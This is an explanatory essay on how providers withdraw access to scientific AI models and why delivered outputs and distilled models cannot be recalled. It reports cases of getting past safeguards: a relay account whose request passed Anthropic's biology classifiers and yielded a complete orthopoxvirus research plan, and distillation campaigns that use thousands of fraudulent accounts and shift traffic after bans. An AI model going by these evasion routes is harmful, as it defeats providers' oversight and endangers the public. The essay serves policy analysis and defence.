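# Revoking access to scientific AI models: delay, and knowledge that cannot be recalled

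## Access to scientific AI models and how it is withdrawn

Scientific models are AI systems that people use for research, and they come in two kinds. General assistants with strong scientific skills take a question in ordinary language and return an explanation, an experimental plan or working analysis code. Specialised tools, such as Evo 2 for DNA and ProGen2 for proteins, take a sequence or a structure and predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. The two kinds can work together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, reports in its September 2026 launch post *Made with Fable 5.1* that it gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a set of open-source protein design and folding tools and sent the model's designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound to their target, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% in the field.

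A provider is the organisation that runs a scientific model and decides who may use it. Providers hold back some biological and chemical capabilities because the same help can serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The company also reports that, on its own assessments, Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning that the actor would do markedly better at the task with the model than without it. Refusing all such requests would be cautious, but it would shut out most professional biologists. Access programmes let vetted biologists use the withheld capabilities, on the understanding that the provider can later withdraw access.

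### Hosted use and downloaded weights

A provider can withdraw access to a model only while users' requests pass through computers it controls, as they do when the model is hosted. The provider can then refuse a request or send it elsewhere. In Fable 5, small automated systems called classifiers screen the requests. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology requests this way. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for health and classroom questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

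Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, can run it privately on sufficient hardware. The developer receives no requests to screen and has no account to close. Evo 2 and ProGen2 are open-source models. People who hold such models can also improve them without the developer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, working from public source code alone, made seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times faster with identical outputs.

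A developer may vet people before giving them a model file, but cannot take the file back afterwards. Revocation therefore works only for hosted models, and someone who loses access to a hosted assistant keeps any specialised tools already on their machine.

### Credentials, revocation, expiry and suspension

A credential records that a person or institution has passed vetting, and one or more providers accept it as grounds for access. It can take forms other than a certificate. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company turns an approved application into a "grant" to the applicant's organisation, which takes effect only in the workspaces the organisation assigns it to.

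The holder of a credential may get a stronger model, looser filtering, or both. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model, offered to the public as Fable with strict safeguards and to vetted users as Mythos with more permissive ones. The credential therefore removes part of the filter that would have blocked a dangerous answer when the user asked for it. In place of that part, the provider relies on its earlier judgement of the user and on whatever its monitoring detects later.

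A broad credential gives a user access to all restricted capabilities at once and lasts until something goes wrong. A provider can instead divide access into tiers, each with its own capabilities, limits and vetting. Under incremental access, users start at a low tier and move up as they show need and good conduct.

Access can end through expiry, revocation or suspension. Expiry happens on a date set in advance, so it closes an account even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. Revocation withdraws the credential or account before that date, so somebody has to find a reason and act on it. Suspension stops access temporarily, typically while the provider investigates a suspicion. A provider can suspend access on weaker evidence than it would want for revocation, and therefore sooner, but suspension has no more effect than revocation on what the user has already copied. Revocation latency is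 the time from the event that justifies revocation until every provider refuses the user. The last part of this time, from one party's decision to revoke until all providers enforce it, is called propagation.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs several programmes for the life sciences. The most prominent centres on GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI opened it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States in April 2026 with *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* named Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September.

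An applicant must conduct legitimate research with clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. During the research preview, which has since ended, OpenAI's application form (*Request access*) also required a government ID check and a designated person accountable for safety. On the form, OpenAI asked customers to enforce "timely access revocation" among their own staff, so customers were partly responsible for withdrawing access.

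OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers that GPT-Rosalind now has. Discovery uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model and covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology, and its newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of approved organisations. Discovery customers need another review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research. This makes some sense if Research customers have given stronger grounds for trust, but it means the most capable models are less strictly monitored.

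Inside a customer organisation, an administrator switches the model on for approved users. Where a workspace uses custom roles, a change may not take effect for up to five minutes, and one role may still grant a permission that another denies. To remove one person's access, an administrator therefore has to check every role and group that person belongs to.

US university laboratories have a separate route, the Rosalind Academic Plan, which excludes the API (the interface software uses to send requests directly to a model). Teams working on biosurveillance, epidemic modelling or medical countermeasures can apply for free API use through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* page. Recipients include government partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*.

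Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's general-purpose models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* combines the application form with the contract terms. An organisation has to prove its identity and show that its biology research fits its institutional mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access.

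These terms are the most explicit about withdrawal of any that OpenAI has published for its biology programmes on these pages of its site. The company may take any action it deems necessary, at its sole discretion, including suspending or terminating access without refund, demanding further documents, attaching new conditions or pursuing legal remedies. False information on the form is a material breach. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and must cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms. The listed powers do not expressly include requiring the customer to return or delete outputs. To have files destroyed, OpenAI would have to rely on the general reference to legal remedies or on the main services agreement, which these terms supplement.

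The third programme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, serves select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They receive more detailed answers in dual-use areas, where the same information can help or harm, but the models still block outputs associated with weaponisation. OpenAI promises to monitor closely for abuse. Its description of the programme states that its usage policies still apply but gives no other terms for withdrawing access.

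### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological research. Before it opened more widely, most researchers in biology and chemistry had to settle for the Opus models because Fable blocked professional biology, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledged. Anthropic developed the Mythos access with the US government and in early September offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. It has since released a newer model, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life science researchers to the same programme.

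The nearest guide to how access is withdrawn is a sister programme in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email to one customer, the company limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses the customer described in its application. It says it will monitor use on an ongoing basis and reserves the right to "revoke or narrow" the relaxation if the customer's activity falls out of bounds. Narrowing would leave the customer with some of the access. The email governs only the cyber programme, though it would be odd if Anthropic had kept weaker powers over biology.

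Some programmes for scientists do not involve a credential of this sort. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers API credits, but no access to non-public models and no exemption from Anthropic's usage policy. A researcher who loses the credits can still pay to use the same models.

### No shared credential in the published terms

A credential that gives access to restricted models at several providers still appears to be only a proposal, since the terms described above do not include one. Each company runs its own application, and approval can be narrow even within one company. When OpenAI approves a ChatGPT workspace, a separate API organisation at the same customer still needs its own approval, and a university email address does not give one laboratory the access approved for another. Anthropic's cyber programme requires a separate application for each organisation account.

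An approval currently opens only one provider's models, which limits the damage if the approval was a mistake. A ban is also limited to one provider, so other providers have to learn of it some other way and decide for themselves how to respond. Some of this information is shared informally. Associated Press (2026) reported that when Anthropic found malicious uses of its models in 2026, it blocked them and shared information with governments and industry partners.

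### The argument from irreversibility

All these powers concern future access, and doubts about revocation begin with the outputs that a user already holds. The argument has four premises:

1. Users copy outputs out of the model as it produces them.
2. No provider can erase those copies.
3. Grounds for revocation usually come to light after use.
4. Some outputs suffice for serious harm without further access.

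It follows that revocation limits only later use. For outputs that suffice on their own, the decision that matters is therefore the grant.

Extraction means obtaining a model's outputs and keeping them outside the provider's control. Ordinary research use does this without theft or hacking, such as when a scientist pastes an answer into a notebook or a program saves it to a file. For large datasets, OpenAI suggests that researchers point GPT-Rosalind at a local directory or another approved store and turn useful analyses into repeatable workflows. From the start, the customer can hold much of what such work produces.

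Retained knowledge is whatever the user still has after access ends, including text, files, code, any model weights, and understanding. A contract can forbid its use and a court can punish it, but neither can guarantee that every copy is gone. Technical marking does not change this. Anthropic now adds an invisible watermark to text from its newest models, so that someone with its detection tool can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a passage. The watermark might help an investigator recognise a text as Claude's, but it contains no information about the user, so it cannot by itself identify who obtained the text. It also cannot bring the text back.

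Providers usually revoke access after the user has received answers from the model, but they can sometimes act earlier. A classifier may flag a request before the model answers, and the provider may revoke access for the attempt alone. A false statement in an application may surface before the first login. However, vetted users work with relaxed filters, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. OpenAI's 24-hour rule for customers helps only once somebody suspects something. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a data arrangement in which business customers store the data themselves and by default carry out any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect misuse under this arrangement, but some of the judgement about a suspicious user would rest with that user's employer.

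The claim that some outputs suffice is the most contestable of the four, because it depends on who holds the output and what it contains. An experienced team with a laboratory may need only a finished design. A beginner with the same file may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, and would need to return to the model each time an experiment failed. OpenAI lists wet-lab troubleshooting among the uses of GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provides operational support on others. Revocation ends further troubleshooting and support, but the user keeps any complete answer they have already saved.

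If very few outputs are enough on their own, the conclusion could be true but matter little in practice. The four premises also do not favour any particular way of granting access. The claim that the grant is what matters supports granting access in steps only if dangerous users reveal themselves at the lower tiers, or at least obtain less there and some of them never get further. The obvious difficulty is a patient user who behaves well until given access to the top tier.

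## What a user keeps after access ends

Some kinds of retained knowledge are easier to delete than others, but an outsider cannot verify the deletion of any of them.

| What the user keeps | Can the user delete it? | Can a contract require deletion? | Can anyone verify deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written protocols | Yes, if they can find every copy | Yes | No |
| Design files and sequences | Yes, but not a molecule already made from them | Yes | No, though a hidden mark may help trace a leak |
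| Working code | Yes, including old versions | Yes | No |
| Downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | No, though an identifier may help trace a leak |
| Models trained on outputs | Yes, by deleting the whole model | Yes | No, and their origin may be hard to prove |
| Understanding | No | No, only limits on use and disclosure | No |

### From protocols to understanding

Written protocols are hard to trace because a user can reword them without losing their content. The user can delete the original file and keep the same steps in a notebook, with nothing to connect the notes to the model. Copies also end up in emails, backups and colleagues' folders during ordinary work, so even an honest user may not know where they all are.

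Altering a molecule can stop it working, so a design file or a sequence tolerates fewer changes and is somewhat easier to trace. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) discusses hiding an identifier in a DNA sequence through its codons, the groups of three DNA letters that each specify one building block of a protein. Several codons can specify the same building block, so the choice between them can hold a mark without changing the protein. Officials who found a leaked file could then trace it to its source. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that such marks are hard to preserve through editing, synthesis and laboratory work, and that developers still need to make them difficult to plant as false evidence.

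A script that sends requests to the provider's API stops working when the account closes, but a script that the model wrote to run on the user's own computer keeps working. Programmers also tend to store past versions of their code, so the project's history may still contain lines that the user has deleted from the current file.

Downloaded weights matter more than other saved files, such as protocols or designs, because they can produce new answers. One institution can also hold many copies. Researchers can obtain the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, for non-commercial work, and on Boston University's shared computing cluster each user has to download a personal copy. If the university lost the right to use the model, someone would have to find every copy.

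A user can also train a second model to imitate the first, using the first model's answers as examples. Deleting the saved answers afterwards does not change the second model, so the user would also have to delete that model or retrain it without those answers. To check, an outsider would have to obtain the second model and establish where its abilities came from.

Revoking access does not remove what a user has learned. A clause that forbids a scientist to disclose or apply that knowledge is hard to enforce when the same point appears in textbooks or when the scientist could have worked it out alone. Losing files also matters less to a user who understands why a design works, because they may be able to rebuild part of it.

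### Why nobody can verify deletion

A digital copy contains the same information as the original, and making one leaves no trace in the original. A provider's records can show that it sent a file, but not how many times the recipient copied it afterwards. The recipient can sign a statement that the file was deleted, or show an inspector an empty folder, and still have a copy on a memory stick. An inspection that finds a copy proves that someone broke a promise to delete it, but inspections can do little to confirm that no copies remain.

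Designers of encrypted file systems met this problem more than twenty years ago and chose to work around it. *Plutus* (Kallahalla, Riedel and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that stores encrypted files on servers nobody has to trust, while each file's owner gives the keys to chosen readers. To remove a reader completely, the owner would have to re-encrypt every file that person could open and send new keys to the remaining readers. This would be constant work at a large institution. Seven months of logs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contained 29,203 removals of users from access lists.

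In Plutus, the owner instead leaves an old file as it is until somebody changes it, and only then encrypts it with a new key. Kallahalla and colleagues argue that this practice, called lazy revocation, weakens security only slightly, because the removed reader could have copied the old files before losing access. They credit it to Cepheus, an earlier file system that Kevin Fu developed in his master's thesis, *Group sharing and random access in cryptographic storage file systems* (1999).

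Plutus also needs keys that let the remaining readers open old and new files without storing a separate key for each version. It uses RSA, a common form of public-key encryption. The owner computes the next key from the current one with a secret number $d$:

$$K_{v+1} = K_v^d \bmod N$$

Authorised readers can go the other way with a number $e$ that they hold:

$$K_{v-1} = K_v^e \bmod N$$

Here $v$ is the version of the key and $N$ is a large number that the owner and readers share. Someone removed at version $v$ can still compute every earlier key but not version $v+1$. They keep what they could read before their removal but cannot read anything written after it. A scientist whose AI account has closed is in roughly the same position.

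In his later doctoral thesis, Fu calls the two outcomes eviction and revocation. Eviction blocks a former member from future content, while revocation also blocks past content and makes sense only where members must prove their authorisation every time they open something. Fu writes that revocation "is not a design option" once a publisher has handed content over, since the member may have saved a copy. In Fu's terms, a provider can revoke use of a hosted model, but it cannot revoke outputs it has already delivered and can only evict the user from future ones.

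*Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption*, by Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters, describes a case that makes a good objection to lazy revocation. A dismissed employee has kept his old key and breaks into the file server. While employed, he may have opened only the files he needed, perhaps because access logs would have exposed a mass download. Locking the old files then protects everything he could have copied but did not. Sahai and colleagues devised a form of encryption that lets the server do this for all stored files, however old, without ever holding a secret key.

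This objection applies to AI providers as well. A user may have left conversations, uploaded data and unfinished projects on the provider's servers. Closing the account promptly withholds whatever they have not exported, along with answers to questions they have not yet asked. Lazy revocation is a reason to stop trying to recover delivered outputs, but it does not justify leaving the account open.

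### Certified deletion

Cryptographers have found a way for someone to prove they deleted data, if the data is encoded in quantum states. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare the idea to returning a locked safe. If you never had the key, returning the safe proves that you can no longer get the contents. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't prove this, because you could have kept a copy. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, so a message encoded in them behaves more like the safe.

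In their scheme, the sender encodes random bits in qubits, which are single quantum particles or similar systems. Each qubit is prepared in one of two bases, or ways of encoding and measuring a bit. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the bit, but measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender scrambles the message with the bits encoded in the first basis and keeps those in the second as a check. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second basis and sends back the results. This destroys the bits needed to unscramble the message but returns the check bits correctly. Because the recipient does not know which qubits hold the check bits, trying to spare the others risks errors in the check.

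The proof rests on an uncertainty relation for $n$ qubits:

$$H_{\min}^{\epsilon}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}^{\epsilon}(Z \mid Z') \ge n$$

The first term measures how hard it is for an adversary with the information $E$ to guess $X$, the results in the first basis. The second measures how much more information someone would need to reconstruct $Z$, the results in the second basis, from the recipient's answer $Z'$. The small number $\epsilon$ allows for a chance of failure. When the recipient's answer is accurate, the second term is small, so the first must be large, and the recipient cannot know the bits that would reveal the message.

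Broadbent and Islam say current quantum technology is good enough for certified deletion, since the honest parties only have to prepare and measure single qubits. The obstacle for AI outputs is that the recipient must prove deletion before receiving the key. Someone who has both the encrypted message and the key can read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing proof of deletion. Certified deletion therefore works only for a message the recipient has never read, and a scientist has to read a model's answer to use it.

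Later schemes do not remove this limit. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption and suggests that it could help people who upload encrypted data to a quantum cloud server and later want proof that the server no longer has it. The server in that example does not need to read the data. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes related work by Bartusek and Khurana on homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. The computer could do useful work on the data and then prove that it had deleted it, but the result would stay unreadable until somebody decrypted it.

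### What contracts can require

Contracts can at least make keeping a copy riskier. That risk probably matters to a university with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will matter much less to someone already planning a serious crime.

AlphaGenome is a model that interprets how DNA regulates genes, and non-commercial researchers can download its weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allows Google to end a user's rights at any time. The user must then immediately delete all copies of the weights, outputs and derivatives "in your possession or control", and stop using and distributing them. Derivatives include written descriptions substantially derived from the outputs, and any other model trained on the outputs to perform similarly. Apart from the user's own understanding, the duty therefore covers most kinds of retained knowledge. It does not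 cover AlphaGenome's source code, because Google releases that under a separate open licence.

The terms do not provide for a deletion certificate or an inspection. They also allow users to pass the weights to other non-commercial organisations if they include a copy of the terms. A user who loses access has no control over those copies, and the terms do not require them to tell Google who received one. Anyone who accepts the terms must confirm that Google has never ended their access to AlphaGenome for a breach, but a banned user could lie.

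Google acknowledges in its terms that breaches in scientific research can take time to become apparent. The terms allow either side to bring a claim for at least two years after it learned, or should have learned, of the facts. Google can also ask a court for an order against a threatened breach, but both remedies help only after someone has found evidence.

Google puts more effort into tracing copies of AlphaFold 3. According to Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, every file of weights contains an identifier unique to that request. Users may share the weights only within their own organisation, and may not train similar structure-prediction models on the outputs. Google may keep its record of who downloaded the file for an extended period, even if that person deletes their Google account. If a copy appeared online with its identifier intact, Google could work out whose it was.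 The identifier does not help with a copy that somebody quietly keeps on a private machine.

Both sets of terms are mainly meant to keep the models out of commercial use, not to address weapons, though AlphaGenome's terms also prohibit dangerous and malicious activities. Even so, AlphaGenome's deletion requirement goes further than the powers OpenAI lists for access to restricted biological help.

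Organisations with sensitive research data can avoid some of this by not handing out copies. In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is held and can take away only outputs that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, for example, works this way with health data in England. Bloomfield and colleagues propose such environments for the two most restricted of their five levels of pathogen data. They would extend the checks to dangerous sequences and executable protocols, and would bar users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

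This leaves the user with less to delete, but it is expensive, particularly when the environment must also supply enough computing power to train AI models. The proposal covers only newly created data, because many older pathogen datasets are already public. An AI provider could keep its models' outputs in a similar environment, but a laboratory would still need to take a design out to make it, and the researcher would remember some of what they read.

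Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. The same check would make sense before revocation, since a user who expects to lose access has a strong reason to copy what they can. Announcing a review in advance gives the user time to do so.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, had been able to copy Dutch centrifuge technology before he lost access to it. He joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam, in May 1972, according to an extract from David Albright's book published by Simon & Schuster. FDO was part of a company that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a consortium of British, Dutch and German organisations that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines can produce material for reactor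 fuel or bombs.

*Part 1* (2021), a post summarising a British government file on the affair, describes what Khan could see. The file gives two versions of how he got access. In one, he was not cleared for secret documents and received them through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared, but a security officer failed to inform the joint commission that had to approve people from outside the three countries. In either case, he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He could also take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* dates his entry to the enrichment plant at Almelo to 1974, the year India tested its first nuclear device.

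Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975 after security concerns emerged. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, he worked in the Netherlands until December of that year and then returned to Pakistan. It came out later that he had asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. Moving him off the project kept him from documents he had not yet seen, but it came too late for those he had.

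Khan also kept his contacts after his job ended. From Pakistan, he approached Urenco's staff and contractors for more information, sometimes through intermediaries. Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes that were probably meant for centrifuges, and Khan visited the factory that made them. He could still travel to the Netherlands because the seriousness of what he had done did not become known until 1979.

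The Dutch investigation then had to reconstruct events several years old, and it established more about what Khan could have copied than about what he took. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, a secret official report of July 1979 found that he could have copied the 4M centrifuge, a very advanced design at the time. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, on the same site, quotes the heavily censored version that the government later published. In it, the investigators say they could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them on, though they thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him.

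The designs remained useful for decades. In the summer of 2003, United Nations inspectors uncovered a large enrichment programme in Iran based on Urenco's designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. In February 2004, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993, starting more than ten years after he had left FDO.

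Part of the failure was in vetting. According to *Part 1*, officials assumed that someone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for building nuclear weapons, although the clearance process had a different purpose. A provider could make the same mistake by treating a credential that confirms someone's identity and employer as evidence that they can be trusted with dangerous biology. Better vetting in 1972 might still have missed Khan's intentions, since the file contains no evidence that he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. *Part 1* raises the possibility that India's test changed his mind, and criticises the Dutch for not reviewing staff after they were hired.

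Khan's case differs from that of an AI user in several ways. He had access to designs from a working industrial programme, while a model's output may be new and untested, and some of it will be wrong. He also spent three years around centrifuge specialists he could question, which would have given him tacit knowledge that an AI user may lack. An AI provider may have a full log of what it sent to a user, which the Dutch investigators did not have for Khan. Uranium enrichment also requires thousands of specialised parts. Some dangerous biological work probably requires far less equipment, so there may be fewer chances to notice a biological programme after access ends.

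Khan's requests for more information after 1975 suggest that what he took home was incomplete. Losing access did limit him, but he could make up for part of the loss through former colleagues and suppliers.

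## How quickly useful knowledge can be extracted

How much Khan could have taken home by a given date depended on when the valuable centrifuge papers reached him. Similarly, if two users of a scientific model each have a month of access before the provider revokes it, one may have obtained everything of value on the first afternoon, while the other may still lack the essential part when access ends.

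### Three shapes of extraction

Suppose a user needs 30 days of access to get everything they want from a model. Let $V(t)$ be the share of the total value (usefulness for causing harm) that the user has obtained by day $t$. If the provider revokes access on day $T$, the user keeps $V(T)$ and never gets the other $1 - V(T)$. The damage done before revocation therefore depends on both the delay and the shape of $V$.

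A user may get most of the useful knowledge from one early output, such as a complete design or procedure received on the first day, and gain little from later questions. Value can also accumulate steadily, as when someone collects thousands of small answers that are each worth about the same. A long project may yield almost nothing useful until the end, for example when a design needs many rounds of laboratory testing and correction before it works.

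| Shape of extraction | Kept if access ends on day 20 | Kept if access ends on day 10 | Kept if access ends on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive output on day 1 | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Steady accumulation over 30 days | Two-thirds | One-third | One-fifteenth |
| Long project that pays off on day 30 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

If a provider shortens its delay in revoking access from 20 days to 10, a user who collects knowledge at a steady rate keeps half as much. The change does nothing against a user who got what they needed from a single output, because only refusing that request would have stopped them. It also does little against a long project, because revoking access on day 20 was already early enough to stop it.

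The bottom row is optimistic because it assumes that the user cannot finish without the model. An experienced team with two-thirds of a project done may be able to work out the rest, or get it from another provider. A provider also usually can't tell which kind of user it has, because the first questions of a long project can look much like a request for a single answer.

### A slow case and a fast one

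Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, provides the most detailed public evidence on how researchers extract sensitive biological help from AI models. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Five of its case studies concern biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

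One of the five investigations began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people in the case studies are working scientists who used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

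In the slow case, a researcher was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data, prioritising experiments and writing up the work. Such research can help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also show someone how to create a dangerous strain.

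Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of these exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in its weakest class. The company estimates the uplift was limited, mostly clerical, and substantially lower than a more capable model would have given. It believes the project was at a very early stage.

The researcher seems to have gained useful knowledge steadily over a long project. An earlier ban would have left the researcher with fewer weeks of help, but each week apparently helped little. The files suggested that the research group already had virus samples, so the researcher could probably have continued without Claude, though more slowly.

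In the fast case, a relay service passed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers to Claude through one account, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within days. In about an hour, one customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing, statistical plan and contingency strategies. The classifiers let this through because the proposal focused on weakening a virus by deleting one of its genes, although knowing what such a gene does could also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen it.

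After that hour, a ban could no longer affect the document. To carry out the experiment in the grant application, the applicants would still need funding and months of laboratory work, and they might need more help from a model. The case shows how quickly a user can obtain a full research plan, but not that the plan was enough for anyone to cause harm. Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift for this case.

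Both accounts come from Anthropic, which withholds the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents or techniques, so outsiders cannot easily check them. It also chose its case studies for being notable, so they are weak evidence of how often such cases occur. The low estimate of uplift in the bird flu case reflects well on Anthropic's safeguards. The company also concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities, and it runs such a programme itself.

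### Distillation as bulk extraction

Bulk extraction is easier to measure because it produces enough repetitive traffic for providers to count. The best-measured form is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. US providers accuse several Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

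Anthropic released its first large set of figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

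The campaigns in Anthropic's September report were mostly larger, and some were much faster:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
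| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The daily averages are totals divided by the number of days, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns lasted all three months. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

The US government makes similar accusations with vaguer numbers. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an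 English word. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The advisory draws partly on what AI companies had already disclosed, so it is not fully independent confirmation of their figures.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Its operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, activity began at a low level on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. The company linked over 15,000 users to related activity and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

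The campaign therefore lasted about four weeks, but OpenAI stopped it within four days of the sharp rise.

It is unclear how much the operators obtained before then. OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). It attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

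### Why a ban leaves the trained model in place

Banning the accounts cuts off further examples, but neither a ban nor deleting the saved answers affects a student model that has already been trained on them. The student model runs on its developer's own computers without connecting to the teacher model.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's outputs to help train three successive versions of its Qwen model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Even if the ban had ended the campaign, Alibaba would still have had any model it had already trained. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained this way, anyone could have a copy.

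A developer may not even need an account. Anthropic reports that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' exchanges. Even if a provider banned every account involved, the vendors could still sell the conversations.

A ban partway through a campaign limits what the student learns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a student's capabilities depend in part on both the number of outputs its developer can obtain and the computing power available for training. Since outputs accumulate steadily during a campaign, the question is how soon there are enough to be useful.

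Two estimates in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, give a rough idea of the speed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150–400 billion tokens, or about 9,400–25,000 per exchange. If Alibaba's exchanges were of similar length, its campaign would have produced 28–75 billion tokens a day at peak speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign would have produced that many tokens in about two to six hours.

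Not all of that text would have been usable for training, and Lambert's estimate may include the prompts as well as the answers. If only a tenth was usable, collecting the same amount of usable text would have taken roughly one to two days. A provider that needs a week to identify a campaign of this size would be too late to prevent a substantial training run.

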